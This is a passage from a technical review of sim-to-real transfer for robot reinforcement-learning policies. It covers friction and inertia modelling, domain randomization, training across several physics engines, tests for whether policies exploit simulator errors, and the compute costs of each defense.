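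The researchers then moved each joint back and forth and fitted its inertia, its viscous friction, which grows with speed, and its static friction, which they simplified to a constant torque that opposes motion. Static friction in the lower-leg motor was 0.44 newton-metres, or 0.98% of the maximum torque, compared with 0.13% on the Go1, a common four-legged robot. The difference came largely from waterproofing, since removing the sealing rings cut the friction by 70%.

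Varying the simulator's viscous friction could not make up for the missing static friction. At a joint speed of 0.5 radians per second, the real joint resists with about 0.48 newton-metres of torque, nearly all of it from static friction. To match that, the simulated viscous friction would have to be about 14 times its measured value, but the researchers varied it only up to 1.2 times. At 5 radians per second, that much viscous friction would make the simulated joint resist about six times as strongly as the real one.

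Adding the measured friction to the simulation did not work either, because the robot stood still throughout training. The researchers think the small, erratic commands of an untrained policy could not overcome the friction. Introducing the friction gradually to an already trained policy made the real robot jitter so badly that it could hardly stand. Training worked when they drew the friction from between 0 and 1.2 times its measured value, so that some worlds had almost none and the policy could learn to walk in those.

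| Training method | In a second simulator, Webots | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization without static friction | Best of the three | Walks backward, falls forward |
| Learned motor model | Fails | Walks unsteadily on flat ground, cannot climb stairs |
| Randomization with static friction | Jitters and jumps, but climbs stairs | Walks stably and climbs stairs |

The learned motor model was a neural network trained on data from the real joints. The data came only from walking backward on flat ground, which may explain why it could not handle stairs.

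The usual randomization ranges did not solve the problem, but randomization did once the simulator included joint friction. The researchers gave no success rates or numbers of trials for these results, and they used a single robot with unusually high friction, so the same omission might have gone unnoticed on a Go1. The study also concerns robustness more than exploitation, since a policy trained without joint friction can fail on a real joint even if the missing friction never earned it extra reward.

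### Legs with a missing linkage

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared broad randomization with a correction to the model. The four-legged robot in the study carries its motors high on the leg, and a linkage transmits one motor's motion to the knee. Simulators handle chains of joints more easily than closed loops like this one, so engineers commonly simulate such a leg as a chain with a motor at each joint, and convert positions and torques between the chain and the linkage.

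This conversion is correct for positions and torques but leaves out part of the inertia. On the real leg, the angle of the knee motor is the sum of the hip and knee angles. If J is the motor's inertia, its energy is

½·J·(hip speed + knee speed)²

but in the chain it is only

½·J·(knee speed)²

When the hip swings and the knee keeps its angle, the real knee motor turns but the simulated one doesn't. The chain model also omits the linkage's inertia. With the knee at 90 degrees, the term that couples the two joints was 0.0023 kg·m² in the chain model and about ten times as large after the researchers corrected it using measurements.

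One alternative is to simulate the closed loop and have the constraint solver keep it closed. Hong and colleagues avoided this because the leg's response would then depend on solver settings that correspond to no physical property of the robot. Instead, they kept the chain and added the missing terms. One version restored only the motors' inertia and damping, and the full version also added the linkage.

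They trained a separate policy in each simulator, and another in the uncorrected chain with heavy randomization. Heavy randomization scaled the inertia of the leg parts by 0.5 to 1.5 and their mass by 0.7 to 1.3, and moved their centres of mass by up to 3 centimetres. For the other policies, the variations were only 5% and 1 centimetre. The robot then walked five laps of a circle with each policy, at a commanded 0.8 metres per second. The overall gap below is the average difference between simulated and real velocity, in walking and turning, as a share of the commanded velocity.

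| Simulator | Overall gap | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, mild randomization | 17.3 ± 1.0% | 0.167 m/s |
| Chain, heavy randomization | 21.5 ± 2.4% | 0.220 m/s |
| Motor terms corrected | 15.7 ± 1.2% | 0.164 m/s |
| Motor and linkage corrected | 9.9 ± 0.9% | 0.074 m/s |

Heavy randomization made the mismatch worse, while the full correction nearly halved it. Scaling an inertia by 1.5 cannot correct a coupling term that is ten times too small.

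Heavy randomization did better in another test, in which the robot stood with one foot on a force plate and rocked its body back and forth five times a second. The root-mean-square difference between simulated and real contact forces was 27.1 newtons with the plain chain, 9.5 with the motor correction and 10.2 with the full correction. Heavy randomization also reduced the error, but less than either correction. This fits the prediction that broad randomization can partly make up for a wrong model.

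In this test, body motion in simulation and on the robot matched to within 5% for every policy, including those whose forces were far off. Comparing motion alone would not have revealed the force errors.

The circling test measures how well the simulator predicts the robot's velocity, not how well the robot walks. Randomization is meant to produce a policy that tolerates an inaccurate simulator, and such a policy can still move differently in simulation and reality. Counting falls or deviations from the command would have been a fairer test of randomization. The ± figures describe variation between laps, not between training runs. Hong and colleagues recommend applying the correction first, then using randomization for the remaining uncertainty. Their correction leaves out backlash, flexible parts and complex friction, among other things.

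### Random forces in place of random parameters

A designer can also randomize without choosing physical parameters at all. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, studied random force injection, in which the program keeps every parameter fixed and adds a random force to each degree of freedom at every time step:

M·a + b = u + Jᵀf + f_random

The random forces average zero, and the designer sets only their maximum size. This took 7 to 13 numbers depending on the task, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for ordinary randomization. Valassakis and colleagues tuned the force limits in a few hours and the ordinary randomization parameters in several days.

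They compared the methods on a robot arm that had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, and tilt a plate so that an object slid to a marked position. They tested each policy 21 times on the real arm in the first two tasks and 7 times in the last. The results table covers policies without memory.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
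| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |

In trials, the policy trained with random forces succeeded more often than the one trained with random parameters, by 18 to 13 in reaching and 17 to 7 in pushing. In sliding, it succeeded once and dropped the object four times, while the policy trained with random parameters neither dropped the object nor reached the target.

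The pushing result is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. The policy trained with random forces succeeded in all of its simulated tests, but the one trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55%, so it had not learned the task well even before transfer. Valassakis and colleagues also allowed themselves at most two rounds of adjustment after seeing results on the robot, which puts the method with more parameters at a disadvantage. They conclude that random forces did no worse than the alternatives and were much easier to set up, but that no method was a strong overall winner.

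Policies with memory mostly did worse on the real arm, and with random forces their success at reaching fell from 86% to 10%. But in OpenAI's puck experiment, the networks with memory did better. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes may have been too short for a policy to infer the dynamics, or that the policies with memory needed more tuning.

Random forces can spoil an exploit that needs precision, such as landing a foot at one exact angle, but they do little to stop a foot from gaining energy each time it bounces. The forces push the foot up as often as down and are unrelated to its motion, so on average they don't remove the energy it gains. To cancel the gain, a force would have to oppose the foot's velocity, as damping does.

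### Forces that depend on the robot's motion

Cha and colleagues designed perturbations that do depend on the motion. At the start of each episode, their program fills a small neural network with random weights. The network receives the robot's state at every step, including joint positions, velocities and contacts, and returns extra torques for the joints and an extra force on the body:

τ_extra = σ·tanh(network(s))

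The factor σ limits the torques to 50 newton-metres and the force to 80 newtons. The weights are never trained and stay fixed during the episode. Each episode therefore has its own consistent, unfamiliar physical law, and the policy has to keep the robot walking under all of them. In some episodes the law may resemble a spring in the joints, and in others friction or soft ground. The network has no constant term, so it applies no perturbation to a robot at rest in its default pose.

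In one study, researchers trained policies in Isaac Gym for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 centimetres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. They compared these with policies trained on random parameters and policies trained on an extended version of random force injection. They tested all three kinds in MuJoCo and Isaac Gym with changes that none had trained on.

| Test | Random parameters | Random forces | State-dependent torques |
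|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with nominal joints (command 0.8 m/s) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Speed with the highest joint damping and friction in the training ranges | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Speed with added joint springs | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Runs still walking after 60 s on soft, rough ground with altered feet | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Episodes completed, parameter ranges as in training | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
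| Episodes completed, ranges 10% wider | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

The joint springs are the clearest test of missing physics, because no draw of mass, friction or damping produces a torque that grows with the joint's angle. Each spring had a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so it applied 50 newton-metres to a joint 0.2 radians from its starting position, as much as the largest torque in training. The policies trained on state-dependent torques kept walking, but at less than half the commanded speed.

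The last two rows are more surprising because the state-dependent method did not randomize mass or ground friction in training, yet its policies did better than the policies trained on those same ranges. The method may cover ordinary parameter errors as well, or the policies trained on random parameters may have been weak. Those policies reached only about half the commanded speed with nominal joints, although Cha and colleagues chose the training ranges after trying narrower and wider ones.

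On the real robot, policies from all three methods walked across an uneven, slippery laboratory floor about equally well. The researchers then fitted different feet that added 3 kilograms each, mounted extra batteries and had the robot walk over a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. They tested policies from three training runs per method. Every policy trained on random parameters fell, while some of those trained on random forces and all of those trained on state-dependent torques got across. The mat is a good test of missing physics because the training floor was rigid.

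Unlike zero-mean forces, a perturbation that depends on velocity can act as damping, so in some worlds it could cancel an energy gain like the bouncing foot's. But Cha and colleagues perturbed only half of the simulated robots, because the policies needed the others to learn a proper gait. An exploit of the unperturbed engine would therefore have worked in at least half of the worlds. That is enough for the exploit to survive with the returns of 30, 0 and 10 in the earlier example. The results are good evidence that a policy can learn to tolerate physics missing from the engine, but almost no evidence that it stops relying on the engine's errors.

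### Several engines in one training run

Lei and colleagues' system, PolySim, trains one policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at once, instead of adding disturbances to one engine. A single learning algorithm uses the experience from all three. A program called the simulator router gives each engine the same robot description, friction settings, control gains, gravity and integration step, as nearly as the engines allow. The remaining differences, mostly in the contact solvers and integrators, serve as the randomization.

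The policies controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to copy 14 recorded human movements. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body exceeded half a metre at any moment. Lei and colleagues also tested the policies in MuJoCo, which none of them had trained in. The success rates were:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
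| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | about 56% |

Policies that were nearly perfect in their own engine often performed far worse in another. Even between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which Hu and colleagues note both run on PhysX, the success rate dropped to 32% in one direction and 14% in the other.

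Training in all three engines raised success in MuJoCo by 52.8 percentage points over Isaac Sim alone, by 44.3 over Genesis alone and by 6.4 over Isaac Gym alone. The paper's headline figure is the 52.8-point gain over Isaac Sim, the weakest baseline. Training in Isaac Gym alone gave most of that gain. Adding engines did not always help, as the policy trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than the one trained in Genesis alone.

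Training on five of the motions in one engine after another helped little. Success in an unseen engine rose by 3.5% for Isaac Sim and 4.9% for Genesis but fell for Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policy forgetting what it had learned in the first engine while it trained in the next.

The comparison between mixing engines and ordinary randomization used a single motion. In MuJoCo, policies trained with random parameters in Isaac Gym or in Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts, while the policy trained in all three engines succeeded every time. But a policy trained in both Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim also succeeded in only 10%. One motion is too little evidence to establish that mixing engines is better than randomizing parameters in general.

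Lei and colleagues report that the policies performed challenging motions on a real G1 without further training. They give no success rates and no comparison with single-engine policies, and they also used ordinary parameter randomization in training. The real-robot tests therefore cannot separate the effect of mixing engines from that of varying parameters.

The paper also contains a theorem that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. The gap is the largest difference between a policy's return in simulation and in reality, over all the policies under consideration. For one engine, it satisfies

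gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · L · Δ

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, L says how sharply the expected return changes from one state to a neighbouring one, and Δ is the largest distance between what the engine and reality do next from the same state and action. A mixture can combine the engines in any proportion, and the theorem assumes that the best combination lies strictly closer to reality than every single engine does.

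The theorem's result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose a bounce should leave energy unchanged. If one engine adds 10% to the energy of each bounce and another removes 10%, an equal mixture is right on average. If one adds 10% and the other adds 30%, every mixture adds between 10% and 30%, so the better engine alone is closest. Engines whose errors point in the same direction do not satisfy the assumption, and nobody can check it without already knowing the real dynamics. The theorem also uses the best possible proportions, which a designer doesn't know, and its mixture chooses an engine afresh at every step, whereas a simulated robot in PolySim stays in the same engine.

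The number of engines an exploit works in matters more than the engines' average error. If each engine supplies a third of the training, a trick that depends on a flaw in Genesis alone works in a third of the worlds. At the returns used above, that is exactly the break-even point, so a trick with a slightly smaller gain would fall below it. A trick that depends on a PhysX flaw may work in both Isaac simulators, or two thirds of the worlds, which would put it well above break-even. An error in the robot description is worse, because the router copies that description into every engine. Hong and colleagues' missing linkage, for example, would be missing from all three.

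## How to tell whether a policy still depends on simulator errors

Those who randomize mostly cite policies that succeed on a robot as evidence that their defense worked. Kurtz and Castro cite simulations without visible artifacts, and those who measure first often cite simulated motion that matches a recording. None of this evidence directly shows whether a policy still relies on simulator errors.

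A direct check is to stop training the policy and run it where the error is missing or different, such as in the same engine at finer settings, in another engine, or on the physical robot.

| Where the frozen policy runs | Numerical error | Parameter error | Model error | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same engine, finer settings | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Nothing, if the control interval stays fixed |
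| Another engine | Differs | Stays only if engineers match every value | Partly differs | Often the observations, actions and starting poses |
| Physical robot | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Sensing, delays, motors, wear |

A drop in reward at finer solver settings is much easier to interpret than a drop on the robot, because moving to the robot changes many more things at once.

### The same engine at finer settings

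The test has four steps:

1. Run the frozen policy for a few hundred episodes at the training settings and record the average return.
2. Halve the time step and double the number of steps per decision, so that the control interval stays the same. Raise the iteration limit and tighten the tolerance.
3. Run the policy again from the same starting states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average return stops changing.

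Friction, masses and contact stiffness stay fixed, because changing them would change the equations the engine solves. Engineers should compare averages rather than single episodes, since tiny differences grow quickly once objects collide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 200 episodes at each solver setting.

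The foot that gained energy under explicit Euler shows what a numerical exploit looks like in this test. If it falls from 10 centimetres onto the springy floor, it rises to these heights after one bounce:

| Time step | Height after one bounce |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 13.7 cm |
| 0.5 ms | 11.7 cm |
| 0.25 ms | 10.8 cm |

The excess height roughly halves with each halving of the step. When a score S depends on the step in this way, engineers can estimate what it would be without the error:

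S(0) ≈ 2·S(Δt/2) − S(Δt)

The last two rows give 2 × 10.8 − 11.7 = 9.9 centimetres, close to the correct 10. The estimate fails if the policy changes its behavior at the finer settings, for example by falling over.

A policy's return can drop at finer simulator settings even if the policy gained nothing from the error, because it may have adjusted its landings to slightly wrong physics and now land badly on an accurate floor. To check for this, engineers can resume training at the finer settings. If the return climbs back to its old level, that score is possible under accurate physics, and the policy had only adapted to the error. If the return levels off well below, the error probably supplied part of the original score. Training can also get stuck for unrelated reasons, so engineers should also train a few new policies from scratch at the finer settings. For the cartwheeling HalfCheetah,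 these tests would have measured how much of its speed a more accurate simulation allows.

If a policy's score doesn't change under stricter solver settings, that rules out only reliance on errors that those settings reduce. A policy that relies on the hovering caused by contact damping, or on PhysX's false overlaps, would keep its score. A policy can also lose reward without having exploited anything, because a shorter time step makes PhysX push overlapping objects apart faster.

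### Another engine

Running a policy in a second engine can expose errors that finer settings leave in place, because the second engine usually has different contact rules and collision detection. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, ran this test on five standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, two other pendulum tasks, HalfCheetah, and a four-legged robot called Ant. They used existing versions of each task for different engines, and trained 100 policies from different random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and engine. They then tested every policy 100 times in each version of its task.

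The pole-on-cart task had three versions. Two ran on the engines Bullet and ODE (Open Dynamics Engine), and the other came from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of standard tasks, which has the pole's equations written directly into its code. The average scores of policies trained with PPO, out of a maximum of 200, were:

| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
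| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

The other tasks had versions in MuJoCo and Bullet. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are other reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | MuJoCo, tested in MuJoCo | MuJoCo, tested in Bullet | Bullet, tested in Bullet | Bullet, tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, DDPG | 17 | 105 | 175 | 6 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | 199 | 112 | 182 | 2 |
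| Pendulum, SAC | 199 | 130 | 153 | 2 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,762 | 401 | 1,488 | 112 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,709 | 1,141 | 1,855 | 95 |
| Ant, TD3 | 600 | 345 | 2,012 | −1,407 |
| Ant, SAC | 138 | 448 | 956 | −155 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from, and that no algorithm generalizes when it trains in Bullet. They think the failures most likely come from differences in how the engines implement the dynamics. But they don't report matching masses or action scaling across versions, and several results look more like the effects of mismatched tasks than of exploits.

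A pole on a cart has no feet or colliding objects, so its simulation has little room for contact errors. The stepping error is small too. If a one-metre rod standing on a fixed hinge starts to tip, its tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.26 seconds. Explicit Euler with a 20-millisecond step slows that growth by about 4%. A policy that can balance a pole for nearly 200 decisions is unlikely to lose it after 13 because the pole fell 4% faster. A different pole length or push strength could easily cause that failure.

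Numerical error is an even less likely explanation for the pendulum scores of 2. In the standard MuJoCo version, the policy earns one point per decision while the pole stays up, so these policies let the pole fall after two or three decisions, when almost no numerical error could have built up. A policy would fail this quickly if it received its readings in a different order, or if the engine multiplied its commands by a different factor.

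The DDPG policies trained in MuJoCo did six times better in Bullet than in MuJoCo, which suggests that Bullet's version of the pendulum is easier. If so, training in MuJoCo may only seem better because moving from a hard task to an easy one is safer than the reverse.

The HalfCheetah result is also uninformative because a transfer test requires a policy that succeeds in the engine it trained in. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro count the result as a successful transfer, but policies trained with TRPO, another algorithm, averaged −452 in Bullet and −1,490 in MuJoCo in the engine they had trained in. Most of them had apparently not learned to run, so they had no skill to transfer.

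### Inputs that only one engine fills in

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro expected poor transfer from Bullet to MuJoCo on the Ant task because most of the readings in the Bullet version were dummy variables. They don't name the source of their Bullet version, but their description fits the copies of MuJoCo tasks that Ellenberger (2018) wrote for Bullet in *PyBullet Gymperium*.

The GitHub user seolhokim (2021), in *AntMuJoCoEnv-v0 contains many unnecessary states*, printed one observation from Ellenberger's Bullet copy of Ant. The last 84 of its 111 numbers were zeros. In MuJoCo, those 84 places hold the external forces and torques on 14 parts of the scene, six numbers for each. Ellenberger replied that he had added the zeros to match the length of MuJoCo's observation because he couldn't find a description of the missing values. He hoped that policies from MuJoCo would eventually perform similarly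 in Bullet, but he didn't expect the two engines to respond identically to the same actions.

Contact-force inputs that are always zero during training can ruin a transfer even if neither engine has an error. Training adjusts each weight in the policy's first layer in proportion to its input, so the weights on these inputs keep their random starting values. When the policy then runs in MuJoCo and receives nonzero contact forces, 84 sets of random weights turn those forces into noise in the motor commands. This depends on the MuJoCo version, since another user in the same discussion noted that MuJoCo 2.0 also returned only zeros for these forces.

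Other differences between versions are less obvious. Bullet's walking tasks include a flag for whether each foot touches the ground, while MuJoCo's don't. When Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) removed the flags in *Learning to Locomote*, Ant's final return fell, but three other simulated robots did as well as before.

They also varied the starting poses without changing the physics. Policies for a two-legged walker that trained from nearly identical poses averaged a return of 2,459 from those poses. When episodes started from poses spread over 30% of each joint's range, the same policies averaged 644, while policies trained on the wider spread reached 2,359. A walker can therefore lose almost three quarters of its return in a second engine just because the task there starts it in different poses.

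Engineers can look for such mismatches before they blame the engine. They can hang the robot in the air in both simulators, touching nothing, and send it the same motor commands. If the joints move differently, the two descriptions probably differ in a mass, an inertia or a motor setting. The engineers should set the robot on the ground, where the contact rules start to matter, only after the joints move the same way in both simulators. PolySim's router matches most of the settings automatically, so the drop in its policies' scores between engines is better evidence of engine dependence than the scores from separately written pendulums.

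### A motor with a weightless rotor

Copying every value from one engine to the other can cause a false alarm. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym to stand on its hind legs and follow speed and turning commands, then ran the policy in MuJoCo. They trained with Isaac Gym's default inertia of zero for the rotor, the spinning part inside each motor, and note that this value causes failure in MuJoCo.

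The reported MuJoCo tests used a rotor inertia of 0.002 or 0.005 kg·m², and none of these runs failed, although the policy had trained with zero. The failure therefore seems to come from using zero in MuJoCo, not from anything the policy learned in Isaac Gym. An engineer who copied all of Isaac Gym's settings into MuJoCo for a fair comparison would have seen the policy fail and might have wrongly concluded that it was exploiting PhysX.

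Real rotors spin many times faster than the joints they drive, so even a light rotor makes a joint much harder to accelerate. If a robot's lower leg has an inertia of 0.003 kg·m² about the knee, a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates it at 333 radians per second squared. A rotor that adds 0.005 kg·m² reduces this to 125. If the simulation omits the rotor's inertia, the joint may accelerate so fast that it overshoots within one time step, which adds a numerical error to the parameter error. Running MuJoCo with zero rotor inertia and a shorter time step would separate the two. If the robot stayed up, the long step was part of the problem.

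Once the inertia was no longer zero, the robot followed its speed commands about equally well in both engines, but its turning still differed, with a mean squared error in turning speed of 0.17 in Isaac Gym and 0.50 in MuJoCo. Two rows of the results list the same settings and give 0.17 and 0.23 for Isaac Gym, so chance can produce a difference of that size, but the gap between the engines is several times larger. A robot that turns on its hind legs twists its feet against the floor, and the engines may treat friction against twisting differently. The policy may have learned to turn in a way that works only on Isaac Gym's floor, so this gap is a better lead for finding exploitation than the outright failure.

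### Checks during training

While a policy trains, engineers can record the deepest overlap between solid bodies in every episode. If overlap and reward rise together, the policy may be learning to push through things. Engineers should measure overlap at every time step, because it can appear and vanish between two of the policy's decisions. They should also calculate it separately from the engine, which may report false overlaps, as PhysX did with the can and the basket.

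Energy provides another check. Friction and ordinary collisions can remove energy from a robot but never add any, so all of the robot's extra energy must come from its motors:

excess = energy now − energy at the start − work done by the motors

The excess is the energy gained minus the work done. The work is the sum of torque times joint speed times Δt over all steps and joints, plus the work done by any random pushes the designer adds. Energy stored in springs, including springy contacts, counts as energy. The excess should never rise above zero by more than the engine's ordinary stepping error. For example, a 1-kilogram foot dropped from 10 centimetres starts with 0.98 joules. If it bounces up to 13.7 centimetres without help from a motor, the excess is 0.36 joules, and the exploit would show up in the log on the first bounce.

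Either log could miss a simulator error that a policy relies on. A peg that slides smoothly through a wall may gain no energy, so the energy log would not show the error. The overlap log would not show a body that hovers while it slides, because the body overlaps nothing.

Low overlap is weaker evidence that a policy no longer depends on simulator errors if engineers used overlap to filter the training episodes, as Tang and colleagues did. Overlap will then be low whether or not the policy exploits some other simulator error, so engineers need a different quantity, such as energy, for an independent check.

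*FORGE* (2024), a later project on assembly with force sensing, points to another limit of a clean log, which covers only the forces that occurred in training. Tang and colleagues' policies ran with soft controller gains in simulation and pressed with at most 3 newtons, but the gains on the real robot were much higher and allowed forces of 15 newtons or more. Overlap in a springy contact grows with force, so a simulated peg that stays under a millimetre at 3 newtons might go several times deeper at 15. *FORGE* also finds that the force a policy applies on the robot depends largely on the gains, which an engineer sets at deployment. Parts might therefore jam or slide home because of the gains, whatever the policy learned from the simulator.

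### What success on a robot can establish

A real robot has none of the simulator's errors, so a policy that works on one cannot depend entirely on those errors. It may still have learned a behavior that earns extra reward only in simulation, especially if it has memory and can stop the behavior when it doesn't work.

Comparing success rates on robots is difficult even without this complication. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba, 2020) reports eight deployments of the same policy for manipulating a Rubik's cube. The deployments used three robot hands and two sensing setups, with varying wear and calibration error. The average number of successful rotations ranged from 4.3 to 20.3. If a laboratory tested a randomized policy on a fresh hand and an unrandomized one on a worn hand, the difference between the hands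 could hide the effect of randomization or be mistaken for it.

When the researchers compared policies that turn a block, they alternated between them, five episodes at a time, until each had run 20, so that the condition of the hand would be similar for all of them. The difference between averages of 1.55 and 3.35 rotations was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the difference between 3.35 and 3.95 was not (p = 0.54). Twenty episodes per policy can be enough to detect a large improvement, but a modest one could easily be due to chance.

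Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba also tried to predict a policy's success on the robot without running it there. They trained a second network, on the same simulated experience as the policy, to predict how the hand and block would move next, then measured its prediction error on about 500 recordings from real hands. Across policies, a lower error generally went with more rotations. But two policies with almost identical errors, 59.5 and 59.4, averaged 16.5 and 30.7 rotations, so the measure is too coarse to rank policies with similar errors. It is also poorly suited to finding exploits, because the recordings came from other policies and probably don't contain the unusual states in which a policy exploits a simulator error.

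Failure on a real robot is also ambiguous, because sensing, delays or motors may be the cause. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, as well as Xie and colleagues and Cha and colleagues, compared policies with and without randomization using real robots, changed parameters or a second engine, so their results are indirect evidence about exploitation. Better transfer could mean that a policy has stopped relying on solver errors, or only that it copes better with friction and delays that differ from the simulator's.

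A direct way to compare the defenses is to train four groups of policies, each from many random seeds: one at default settings, one with randomized physics, one at finer solver settings, and one with both defenses. Researchers would then freeze every policy and run it at the default settings and at settings finer than any used in training. If randomization removes the dependence on numerical errors, the randomized policies should lose about as little reward at the finest settings as the policies trained with a finer solver. If randomization only teaches policies to tolerate wrong parameters, the randomized policies should do better on the robot than the default group but lose just as much reward as that group when the solver becomes more accurate.

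## What each defense costs in compute

The four groups of policies in that experiment would need very different amounts of compute. Stricter solver settings increase the compute needed for each simulated second. Randomization hardly changes that amount, because drawing a few random numbers at the start of an episode takes almost no time, but the policy needs more simulated seconds before it performs well. Measuring first uses little compute and mostly takes robot time and labour.

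A rough formula separates these costs:

training time ≈ N · [ L + n·(C + r·S) ]

N is the number of decisions in the training run, and L is the time per decision for everything except physics, such as running the policy network and updating its weights. The engine takes n steps per decision. Each step takes time C for collision detection and other fixed work, plus S for each of the solver's r iterations. Stricter settings raise n and r, while randomization raises N.

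Randomization can also raise n. With the springy contacts described earlier, the longest stable step is proportional to the square root of the mass, so a simulator that draws masses as low as half their nominal value needs a step about 29% shorter.

### A run of 200 million decisions

A policy that makes 50 decisions per simulated second and trains for 200 million decisions needs 4 million seconds, or about 46 days, of simulated time. Each decision lasts 20 milliseconds, so the engine takes 4 steps per decision with a 5-millisecond step and 20 with a 1-millisecond step.

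| Time step | Engine steps in the run | Solver iterations in the run, at 4 per step | Solver iterations in the run, at 16 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 800 million | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| 2 ms | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| 1 ms | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |

Reducing the timestep from 5 milliseconds to 1 and raising the solver iterations per step from 4 to 16 multiplies the total number of iterations by 20. The time spent on physics grows by less than that because collision detection runs once per step, regardless of the number of iterations. If the solver takes half of each step at the original settings, four times as many iterations make each step 2.5 times as long, and with five times as many steps, physics takes 12.5 times as long.

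### When physics is not the bottleneck

The effect on the whole training run depends on how much of its time goes to physics in the first place:

| Share of training time spent on physics | Training time if physics takes 5 times as long | Training time if physics takes 12.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 6.8 times |
| 90% | 4.6 times | 11.4 times |

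Physics takes up a small share of the running time when the policy learns from rendered camera images, when its network is large, or when the program keeps copying data between processors. Makoviychuk and colleagues describe an earlier system that simulated on a GPU but copied the results back to the CPU to calculate observations and rewards. If this copying happens once per decision, extra engine steps do not add to it.

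A short run may still be practical even if a defense makes it many times slower. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, Makoviychuk and colleagues simulated a humanoid at up to 200,000 decisions per second, with two engine steps per decision. At that rate, 200 million decisions take 17 minutes, or just under three hours if stricter settings make the run ten times slower. The same slowdown is a much bigger obstacle for a two-week run, which would then take 20 weeks.

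### Settings in GPU training

*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings used for a four-legged robot with driven wheels for feet. The robot completed a 2.8-kilometre outdoor course that included stairs. The researchers trained its policies in an extended version of Legged Gym, a toolkit for training walking robots in Isaac Gym. All the policies make 50 decisions per second.

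| Policy | Time step | Substeps within each step | Engine updates per decision | Rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 5 ms | 1 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Rough terrain | 5 ms | 1 | 4 | 40,000 |
| Flat terrain | 4 ms | 2 | 10 | 20,000 |

The flat-terrain policy trained with an effective step of 2 milliseconds, so each of its decisions took 2.5 times as many engine updates as the rough-terrain policy's. If every round of learning used the same number of robots and decisions, the flat-terrain policy needed about 25% more engine updates in total, even though it trained for half as many rounds. Matsuzawa and colleagues also changed the terrain, friction and rewards for the flat-terrain policy, so its behavior doesn't show what the finer step contributed.

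The list omits the solver's iteration count, so the compute used for physics can't be reconstructed. The count can make a large difference, because it varies eightfold in Isaac Lab's example for contact-rich manipulation, and one object that needs many iterations can increase the compute for everything around it.

Kurtz and Castro's dish-rack replay comes closest to measuring how much stricter solver settings slow simulation. A fixed time step ten times smaller took 8.6 times as long, although error control avoided most of that slowdown. The replay involved no training, so it doesn't show how more accurate simulation affects a trained policy. Using several engines also takes more compute per decision. In PolySim, one round of learning took 5.0 seconds with three engines and 2.1 seconds with Isaac Gym alone.

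### The robot hand of 2018

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) directly measures how much compute randomization adds. OpenAI trained a policy in MuJoCo to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. When the block reached the target orientation, the program set a new target. The score was the number of successful rotations in a row, up to 50, before the hand dropped the block or time ran out.

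Without randomization, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs. It needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours, to reach the same performance in a fully randomized simulation. Most of the extra training taught the policy to handle different physical dynamics.

Both simulations took ten 8-millisecond engine steps per decision. For the same 33-fold increase in physics computation, the researchers could have kept a single simulated world and cut the step to about 0.24 milliseconds. Judging by their tests on the real hand, this would probably have been a poor use of compute. They trained five policies, four with some or all of the randomization removed, and ran each ten times, alternating between policies in case the hand's condition changed.

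| Training simulation | Mean rotations on the real hand | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 18.8 | 13 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No physics randomization | 3.5 | 2 |
| No added effects | 3.5 | 2 |
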